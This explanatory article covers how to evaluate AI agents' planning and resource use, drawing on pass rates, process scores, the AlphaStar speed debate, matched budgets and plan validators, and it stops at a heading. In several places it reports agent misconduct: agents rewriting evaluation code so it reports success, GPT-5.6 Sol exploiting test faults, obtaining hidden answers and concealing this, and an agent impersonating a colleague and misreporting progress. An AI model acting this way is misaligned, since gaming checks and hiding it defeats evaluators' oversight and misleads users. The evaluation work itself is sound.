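# How to evaluate the planning and resource management of AI agents

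## Why does success not show that an agent planned well?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a calendar, and reading the results. People who test agents mostly report a pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. Planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) and resource management (making time, money, computation or stock last until the work is done) both affect this rate. But the pass rate alone doesn't measure either ability, because an agent can complete a task with hardly any plan or fail despite a good one.

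### A small task, step by step

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 320 everyday and professional tasks. In one of the shorter tasks, a user asks the agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title.

A language model can only produce text, so it needs software around it to turn that text into action. This software is called the scaffold, or by some writers the harness. Here the scaffold gives the model the user's request and a list of tools for searching, creating, changing and deleting to-do items. The model replies with a tool call, a search for "Test". The scaffold runs the search and returns, say, four titles. The agent then shows the user the four titles and asks whether to delete them all. The user wants to keep one, so the agent deletes the other three and reports what it deleted and what it kept.

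Those steps make up one run, which is one agent's single attempt at a task. The transcript is the full record of the run: the instructions, the model's text, each tool call and each result. Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word, and the token count is the usual measure of how much computation a run uses. A budget is a limit on what a run may use. Wu and colleagues allow 15 turns and 300 seconds for this task, while other tests cap tokens, tool calls or money.

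### Four abilities in one number

Even this small run requires four separate abilities. The agent has to make a plan, which here means looking before deleting and asking before doing anything irreversible. It has to divide the work into subtasks and put them in a workable order, with the user's confirmation before the deletion. It has to use its limited resources sensibly, since opening every item in a long list one at a time could use up its 15 turns before it deleted anything. And it has to carry out the steps, including passing the right item number to the delete tool.

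In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models execute a plan when they don't have to make it themselves. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The word served as the plan, so the model had nothing left to decide. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering lasted far longer. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Newer models would probably last for different numbers of steps, but the results still show that an agent can fail even with a perfect plan.

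Planning and the division of work are more closely related. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) groups failures in both into one family of error, in which an agent understands the overall goal but breaks it into sub-steps that are wrong, incomplete or badly ordered. The paper contrasts these with action-level errors, such as a mistyped command under a sound plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a goal, conditions that must stay true throughout, a set of permitted actions and a resource budget. An ordinary pass rate measures whether the agent reached the goal, but it reflects the other three only if the test's designer included checks for them.

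An agent can also have one of these abilities and lack another. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, point out that an agent may reach the goal by a roundabout path, or may faithfully follow a plan that does not solve the user's problem.

### Routes to success that need little planning

An agent can pass a test in at least six ways that owe little to planning:

- Speed can decide the result where a time limit cuts runs short, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, report large differences in accuracy from small gains in efficiency.
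- Many attempts raise the odds, so that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time.
- A larger budget can do the same, as in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), where one model gained 6 percentage points after the testers lifted the limits on computing resources.
- A remembered solution needs no plan at all, and according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model that the company probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some of the test's problems.
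- Luck helped one agent in the experiments of Wu and colleagues to a perfect task score, after eight turns of irrelevant searches had ended with the agent stumbling on the answer.
- A flaw in the scoring lets an agent pass without doing the work, and Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents rewrote the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless.

An evaluator can hold speed, attempts and budget equal. Memory is harder to rule out, because a recalled answer looks the same as a reasoned one. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name, which the problem statement did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the name and roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

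A low score does not show that an agent planned badly, either. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce computed results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that a researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Refusals and policy filters can also lower an agent's pass rate without showing anything about its planning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity exercises. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes one agent that refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another that triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%.

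### Scoring the outcome and scoring the process

Outcome scoring compares the final state of the real or simulated world with the goal. Process scoring grades the steps the agent took, which an evaluator reads from the transcript. The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for either. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate customer-management software, found that grading only the reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for four systems, compared with a strict standard that also checked the actions and the resulting records.

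The best argument for scoring outcomes is that they are hard to dispute. Any two evaluators can look up whether a reservation exists. Outcome scoring also lets the agent choose its own method. Engineers at Anthropic tried checking that agents made particular tool calls in a particular order and found the tests too brittle, since agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen. This is a serious objection for anyone studying planning, because a grader who compares every plan with one model plan will mark down a better one. Outcome checks reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In a flight-booking exercise, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better solution than the designers had in mind, and failed the test as written.

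Process scores have a different use: they show why a run worked and whether it would be likely to work again. The scheme of Wu and colleagues is among the most explicit. A language model serves as judge and grades every turn from 0 to 1 on goal alignment (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and verification of results (v). The score for the turn is

g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

and the process score of the run is the average over its turns. Because g multiplies everything else, neat work towards an irrelevant subgoal earns almost nothing. In the lucky run, goal alignment stayed at 0.3 turn after turn during the detour, so none of those turns could score above 0.3, and the whole run ended with a process score of 0.38 beside its perfect task score. Wu and colleagues count a run as a reliable pass only if it reaches 0.75 on the task and 0.60 on the process. Across their runs the two scores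 correlate at 0.466. That is a real connection, but a loose one: a correlation of that size accounts for little more than a fifth of the variation.

On a sample of 50 turns, the judge's scores correlated closely with the average of three human experts (0.91), and four different judge models agreed fairly well with one another. But the default judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the models being evaluated, and it received the highest average process score on the tasks without images. The four dimensions also don't include the quality of the plan itself, so a high process score is evidence of orderly work, which is related to good planning but not the same.

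A judge also cannot always see an agent's plans. Jia and colleagues had to drop their measures of plan quality for a coding agent that never wrote its plans into the transcript. Even when an agent does explain itself, the explanation may be misleading. *GroundEval* (2026) cites research showing that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so it scores only observable actions. This is in tension with one of Kirgis and colleagues' arguments for reading transcripts. They answer the objection that outcomes are what matter by pointing out that an agent which considers deceiving its testers and then answers honestly leaves the same outcome as one that never considered it. That is true, but the evidence for the difference is the kind of text that *GroundEval* declines to rely on. What the agent searched for, opened, changed and checked is more reliable evidence,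 and it is often enough to assess planning.

### Where the difference matters in practice

Success on short tasks can be a poor basis for forecasting success on long ones. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that any mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing t steps is then p to the power t, and Sinha and colleagues derive from this that success falls to one half at a task length of ln 0.5 / ln p. That length is about 69 steps for an agent with 99% accuracy per step and about 693 for one with 99.9%. On a ten-step task, the two agents would succeed roughly 90% and 99% of the time, and an evaluator could easily take them for near equals.

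Real agents do not follow this formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step declined as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, although seeing them did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. The formula also leaves out bad plans, which fail however accurately the agent executes them. To predict performance on long tasks from results on short ones, an evaluator therefore needs to know whether the failures came from execution errors or bad plans, and whether the successes depended on memory or luck, which may not carry over to longer tasks.

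The final result is also not enough to judge risk. In the to-do list example, an agent that deletes the matching items without asking may leave the same list as one that asked first. Wu and colleagues score the task zero if the agent did not ask, which they can do only because they look at its steps. More generally, AISI notes that agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents that receive the same mark for failing, though one made a small syntax error and the other deleted an entire branch of the code.

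Someone choosing between systems needs to know how consistently each one succeeds. In tests by Wu and colleagues on 229 tasks without images, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.4% of the tasks at least once in three runs, compared with 71.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 passed 51.1% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 46.7% for Opus 4.7. A buyer who can discard bad attempts might therefore prefer Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.8 is the better choice for a buyer whose customers see every attempt.

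A small lead on a benchmark may reflect different resource limits rather than better planning. Anthropic's engineers ran the same model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended allowance mostly prevented crashes and did not measurably raise the score. Beyond that, the agent began to solve problems with resource-intensive methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistical task, some models start by installing many software packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others program the mathematics directly and need very little memory. Which approach looks like the better plan depends on the resource limits, which few leaderboards publish. The engineers advise scepticism about leads below 3 percentage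 points unless the setups match, and Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its limits on time, processor and memory so that they do not affect the scores.

Fixing an agent's errors depends most of all on the transcript. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory, sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The waiting was the visible failure, but the agent caused it much earlier by deciding to rename its account.

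The same pattern held across 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The fault typically began about 18% of the way through the run, and in 72% of the runs the transcript contained evidence against the mistake before the failure. These exact percentages are uncertain, because a language model annotated each run only once and rated its confidence as high in only 38 cases. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had labelled earlier, the model placed the origin of the fault before the step that the human labels marked as decisive. According to Wang and colleagues, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

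## How can good planning be told apart from speed and repeated attempts?

The question of speed is older than language-model agents. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a game-playing neural network from the AI company DeepMind, won all ten of its test games against two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II. It had learned from records of human games and from matches against versions of itself. Its victories raised the question of whether it had made better decisions than the professionals or had just acted faster, and evaluators of agents still face this question.

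### The argument over AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's base, with much of the map hidden. The game runs in real time, so a player who stops to think gives the opponent time to act. Playing well requires long-term management of the economy ("macro") and close control of individual units in battle ("micro"). The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute.

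DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the program of the same name averaged 277 actions per minute, well below its opponents Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) and Dario Wünsch (TLO), and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than a higher click rate or faster reactions. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's average was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

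Korzekwa (2019) examined those bursts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress. He compared recordings of AlphaStar's games against MaNa with 15 recordings of professional tournament play.

| Actions per minute | AlphaStar | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the test games (DeepMind) | 277 | MaNa 390, TLO 678 |
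| Average in the second game against MaNa (Korzekwa) | 180 | MaNa 270 |
| Fastest five seconds of that game (Korzekwa) | 495 | MaNa 615 |
| Five-second peaks in combat (Korzekwa) | over 400 in 14 cases, over 500 in six | mostly 200 to 350, none clearly above 450 |

AlphaStar looks slower than its opponents in the first three rows but faster in the last. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, and every action in that burst was accurate. In each of its wins against MaNa, AlphaStar's fastest five seconds were at a rate of about 500 actions per minute or more, while one professional won a tournament game with a combat peak of only 215.

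Korzekwa judged that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but he found this harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics supposed. A count of actions gives a precise click on a moving unit the same weight as a command repeated by holding down a key. To separate the two, he had to judge by eye when a player was mainly fighting, and he was not an expert at the game. AlphaStar also saw the whole visible map at once, so unlike human players, it spent no actions on moving a camera.

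In a later game, in January 2019, MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. This version had also trained for only half as long as the agents that had beaten him, and MaNa had found a flaw to exploit, so we can't tell from this game which of the three mattered.

### What the later limits settled

DeepMind then tightened the rules and entered AlphaStar anonymously in the game's European online league. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, the program had to use a camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) explains that each of these could count as up to three actions on the game's own counter, which put the theoretical ceiling near 800 per minute. The program seems to have stayed far below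 that in practice. The league recordings that Korzekwa looked at peaked at 380, and not during combat.

Under these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents. TLO, who helped design the limits, thought its play felt fair. These results are good evidence that a program could reach the top league without the bursts of rapid actions seen in 2018.

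Evidence from the later program does not show what decided the 2018 games, because that program had trained differently and met different opponents. Limiting the number of actions also does not remove an advantage in accuracy. Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between humans and computers, and that the anonymous games did not directly measure how AlphaStar would cope with an opponent who played it repeatedly to find weaknesses. Korzekwa did see some weaknesses in games that players attributed to AlphaStar, where it trapped its own units behind its buildings and persisted with failing tactics.

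Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar under different action limits. Lowering the limit far enough made the program weaker, but so did raising it, possibly because the program focused on perfecting its control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. A limit applied during training therefore affects what a system learns, in addition to removing an unfair speed advantage.

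An evaluator who sets a time limit is also choosing which skill to test. In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the program's developers, notes that chess without a time limit becomes a simpler problem of brute-force search. With a limit of one microsecond, it becomes an exercise in writing efficient code, with hardly any opportunity to plan.

### Matched budgets

For language-model agents, the resources to control are mostly tokens, money, time and attempts. In a matched-budget comparison, every system gets the same amount of these resources. This also applies when comparing a team of agents with a single agent, since a team can easily use several times as many tokens.

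Mathematics offers a clear example because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Of the five models Epoch ran this way, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

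Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra alone, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent's setup. Over all attempts, the model solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

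All attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. Epoch keeps 3% as the model's official score and reports the other solutions separately because the budgets, setup and number of attempts varied.

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on all ten attempts, while each of the other models failed at both, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its lead. On its own, a difference of two successes to none could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra also solved problems 1, 548 and 571, but each of those solutions cost more than the $300 limit. They show that the model could reach these proofs with more money, but they aren't evidence that it planned any better than its official score suggests.

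Fixed budgets also guard against selective reporting. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the test, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) complain that companies announce the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". People and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This total should not be compared with GPT-6 Astra's two, because it combines the work of different solvers with no stated budget.

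It also matters whether the budget is set in dollars or tokens. Epoch counts spending toward the $300 limit at each model's standard prices, so a model with cheaper tokens gets more of them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) sets a limit of one million output tokens per run and four runs per problem for a separate collection of open problems. A dollar limit suits a buyer, but a token limit comes closer to giving each model the same amount of work, although a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

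Even giving agents exactly the same budget does not isolate planning. In the Erdős test, an agent may find a valid argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, which would be a failure of execution. Epoch describes an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean's library. A single attempt can also contain any number of smaller ones, because the agent keeps working until it finds a proof or reaches a limit. An evaluator therefore has to count the abandoned approaches in the transcript to tell a directed search from trial and error.

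### Curves of success against cost

Testing at a single budget measures performance only at that budget, and the choice of budget can decide the ranking. If Epoch had set its limit at $200 and the runs had gone the same way, all five models would have scored zero.

A cost curve avoids the problem by showing the share of tasks solved at each level of spending. The evaluator records how much each run had cost when it succeeded, then counts the successes at or below each amount. For GPT-6 Astra's benchmark run, the curve is at zero below $218, rises to one solved problem at $218 and two at $247, and stays there up to the $300 limit.

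Using a run with a large budget to estimate how an agent would do with a smaller one gives only an approximation. Epoch's agent can check its remaining time and tokens with a tool, so it might have worked differently with $200 from the start. The cost of the same solution also varies a good deal between runs, as the two prices for problem 1 show. Several runs at each of several budget limits would give a more reliable curve. Epoch lists a test of this kind, which would systematically vary both the budget and the number of attempts, as future work.

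If two agents' curves cross, neither is better at every budget. One may do well on a small budget because it goes straight to a simple method, while the other overtakes it when the budget allows a longer search. If a curve flattens early, more of the same resource won't help, and the evaluator should look for a fault in the plan, the tools or the model's knowledge.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

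Suppose that an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and its chance of succeeding every time is

p^k

Evaluators often call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An agent with a 90% chance per attempt will succeed eight times in a row with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%.

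The weaker agent's 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts is useful to someone who can pay for ten attempts and recognise the good one. Someone who wants to hand over eight jobs and not check them needs the chance of eight successes in a row, which is 43% for the stronger agent and about three in a million for the weaker one. If a report leaves out the number of attempts, the weaker agent's 89% looks almost the same as the stronger agent's 90% on a single attempt. The weaker agent is also more expensive, because at $1 per attempt its successes cost $5 each on average, compared with $1.11 for the stronger agent.

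Retrying is of limited use when nobody can tell which attempt worked. In the Erdős test, a proof checker reliably identifies the successful attempts, and a failed attempt costs only money. But if an agent deletes the wrong files on its first attempt, nine more attempts may not undo the damage, so the relevant measure for such tasks is the success rate on a single attempt.

The formulas also give wrong predictions when applied to an average success rate over tasks of very different difficulty. Epoch reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the five problems it solved and in none of 172 attempts at the others, which makes an overall success rate of about 7%. If the rate had been 7% on every problem, three attempts at each would have solved about 14 of the 68. The model solved five. Repetition helped much less than the formula predicts because the successes were concentrated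 in a few problems. An evaluator should therefore work out the chance of success for each task before averaging.

A few attempts give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. One success in three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. Even six successes out of six only rule out rates below about 54%. Showing that an agent is reliable therefore takes many more runs than showing that it can do something once.

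### Tasks where the clock waits

Another way to take speed out of a test is to let time advance only when the agent acts. Many agent tests already work like this. For example, a to-do list stays the same while a model decides which items to delete, however long the model takes. In StarCraft, by contrast, time keeps moving while players think. Choi points out that the game has no separate planning period, so players have to plan, gather information and carry out their plans all at once.

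A limit on elapsed time makes results depend partly on speed, and a busy server can then cause a run to fail as easily as a slow agent can. Evaluators who don't want to measure speed can limit turns or tokens instead. If a time limit is unavoidable, it should be generous, and the report should state how many runs reached it.

The best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle is the "time horizon" that the research group METR (2026) reports for leading models, and it does not depend on how fast the agents work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the method. METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, records how consistently the model completes each one, and calculates the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That length is in human working time, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds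 OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that it is not how long the agent can run. An agent that finishes a ten-hour task in ten minutes therefore gets the same credit as one that takes all day.

Human time is a rough measure of difficulty here. A long horizon may come from better plans, more accurate execution or both.

The horizon also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model took advantage of faults in the test software, got hold of answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. The magazine R&D World gives the three horizons that METR calculated:

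| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating attempts as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but it may also be too lenient if METR missed some of the cheating. Leaving the attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. It may also favour the model, because if a model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail, excluding those runs removes mainly failures. The figure of over 270 hours counts the shortcuts as successes, so it is the least useful of the three for judging planning.

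### When speed is part of the skill

Not everyone accepts that evaluators should control for speed. A former semi-professional StarCraft player, commenting on the LessWrong post *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argued that the debate about click rates was misguided. In his view, skill at the game is the ability to work out the right actions very fast. Players can move their hands faster than they do in a real match, as MaNa's idle bursts showed, but they are limited by the time they need to think. On this view, AlphaStar beat the professionals at the skill that separates them from amateurs.

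This is convincing as a description of StarCraft but less convincing as a reason to stop separating the two abilities, because speed can hide a gap in planning as long as the task rewards speed. Another commenter recalled the game that MaNa won in January 2019, in which MaNa kept harassing AlphaStar's base with a flying transport. AlphaStar could have built a single unit able to shoot the transport down, but instead it followed it around with three units that could not attack flying targets, a mistake that faster clicking would not have fixed.

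Korzekwa cares about the difference because computers already do many things faster than people, so a faster computer is little evidence of progress in AI. He wants to know whether AI can make better decisions. But a company restoring a failed server while its customers wait loses money every minute, and an adequate plan now may be worth more to it than an excellent one in an hour. The US Air Force also recorded both time and quality when it compared plans from people and software. For users like these, a test that doesn't count time would leave out part of the competence they are paying for.

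Both needs can be met by running the same tasks twice with the same token budget, once in a world that waits for the agent and once against a realistic deadline. Take two invented agents that repair servers:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the world waits | 62% | 78% |
| Success with a ten-minute deadline | 60% | 35% |
| Median time to a successful repair, with no deadline | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |

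Agent B is better at choosing and carrying out repairs, but agent A is the better choice during an outage because B usually misses the deadline. The company would have bought B if it had seen only the score from the first test, and would have thought B was a poor planner if it had seen only the score from the second. B's developers can also tell from the two scores together that they should work on its speed.

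AlphaStar's averages show a risk in the last row, because a median can hide short bursts of actions at the moments that decide the result. For real-time tasks, the evaluator should therefore also report the agent's highest action rate and what it was doing at that point. Success rates should come from single attempts, with any gain from retries reported on a separate line.

Agent B's 78% still reflects both how well it chose repairs and how well it carried them out. To judge the plan, an evaluator has to examine it separately from the result.

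## How can a plan and its division into subtasks be judged?

A computer program can judge a plan with certainty when the task has exact rules. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI, write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. In Blocksworld, a puzzle in which one hand stacks blocks on a table, the action "put down" has the precondition that the hand is holding the block. Its effects are that the block is on the table and the hand is empty.

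A program called a plan validator starts from the initial state and works through the plan one action at a time. It rejects the plan at the first action whose preconditions do not hold. If it gets through every action, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

### From PlanBench to recent models

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) applied this check to language models. In one of its problems, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four steps are enough: take yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4 also took red off blue and put it on the table, which made six steps. The validator accepted the plan because every step was legal and the last one reached the goal. *PlanBench* has a separate task for finding the shortest plan, where the same six steps fail.

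Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced valid plans for 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems. They then renamed everything in the puzzle without changing its rules, so that picking up a block became "attack" and an empty hand became "harmony". GPT-4's success rate fell to 4%, and to 2% when the names were random strings. The researchers concluded that its earlier successes probably came from matching patterns rather than reasoning.

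OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, did far better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. But *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that it solved only 37.3% when the names were random, taking an average of 111 seconds per problem. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

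The *PlanBench* puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, gave each model one attempt without tools, and checked every plan with a validator. For comparison, they ran conventional planners, including Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

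| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

These results overturn the older claim that language models can't solve such problems, but the models used far more computing power than the conventional planners. Each planner ran on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips. The results also differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On the 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

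### What renaming shows about memory

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed a growing share of the terms that describe the state of a Blocksworld problem, while keeping the rules and the shortest plans the same. A model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original terms to 40.0% with all of them renamed. This drop does not prove that the model had memorised the puzzle, because renaming removes two kinds of help at once. Familiar names may help the model recall solved examples from its training data, but they may also make the rules easier to follow, as they would for a person who had never seen the puzzle.

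Renaming the problems also made Gemini 3.1 Pro use many more tokens. It sometimes hit its limit of 65,536, so part of its small drop in performance may be due to that limit.

A high score on renamed problems does not rule out memory either. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. However, recognition does not seem to explain its score. Renaming cut its total by seven problems in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not.

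Testing a model on new problems keeps it from repeating memorized plans, but it can still apply a method it already knows. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known strategy that always works but often wastes steps. Success with this strategy is enough for someone who needs a valid plan, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a kind of problem for which it knows no method.

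### A hidden checker behind ordinary language

Users rarely write their requests in PDDL, so *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) describes 50 tasks in plain English and keeps a PDDL model of each one hidden. In one domain, a server can take on more work only if its load is below its capacity. Ten of the tasks have no solution.

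The systems either wrote a complete plan in advance or acted step by step through tools, where one action with an unmet precondition ended the run. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when planning in advance, but no setup solved more than 40% when acting step by step. In principle, acting should be no harder, because an agent could read the task, write the whole plan and then carry it out within the limit on tool calls. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall to the agents, which changed the state of the world far more often than they inspected it.

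The systems recognised an unsolvable task in fewer than 10% of runs. An agent with this weakness may spend its whole budget on an unreachable goal, and a test with only solvable tasks would not have revealed it. The four models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best systems.

### Judging plans without a checker

Nobody can list the preconditions and effects of every step in "find out why sales fell in March". For open-ended tasks like this, evaluators mostly use a model judge, a language model that scores a plan or a transcript. Jia and colleagues organise the judging around the agent's goal, plan and actions, and call their framework Agent GPA. It has five main measures:

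- **Goal fulfilment**: whether the finished work satisfies the user's goal.
- **Plan quality**: whether the plan was a good way to reach the goal with the tools available.
- **Plan adherence**: whether the agent's actions followed its stated plan.
- **Logical consistency**: whether each step rests on the agent's instructions and on what it had found so far.
- **Execution efficiency**: whether the agent avoided repeated or unnecessary work, whatever its plan.

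Two further measures cover tools. The first is whether the agent chose the right tool for each subtask, and the second is whether it called the tool correctly and read the result faithfully. A separate judge scores the agent on each measure from 0 to 3.

The plan-quality judge looks for steps that use a missing or unsuitable tool or search for information the agent already has. Under its instructions, the judge immediately fails its task if it mentions the execution at all. This rule is meant to prevent hindsight bias. Suppose an agent plans to take prices from a supplier's website, but the site is down. The plan was sound when the agent made it, but a judge that knows the outcome will tend to find fault with it. The same bias would favor a reckless plan that happened to work.

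In Agent GPA, the transcript given to the judge may still include the execution, which the judge has to ignore. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a safer arrangement in which the judge receives only the goal, the list of tools and the initial plan, so the result can't influence its assessment.

Revised plans need different treatment, because judging them requires knowing what prompted the change. Jia and colleagues' judge reads the error messages and tool results that came before the revision. It then decides whether they justified a new plan and whether the new plan addresses the problem without repeating the failed steps. The original failure does not count against the revision. The judge's instructions include, as one example of a fault, an "updated" plan identical to the first one even though the agent had already failed at its first two steps.

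### How well the judges did

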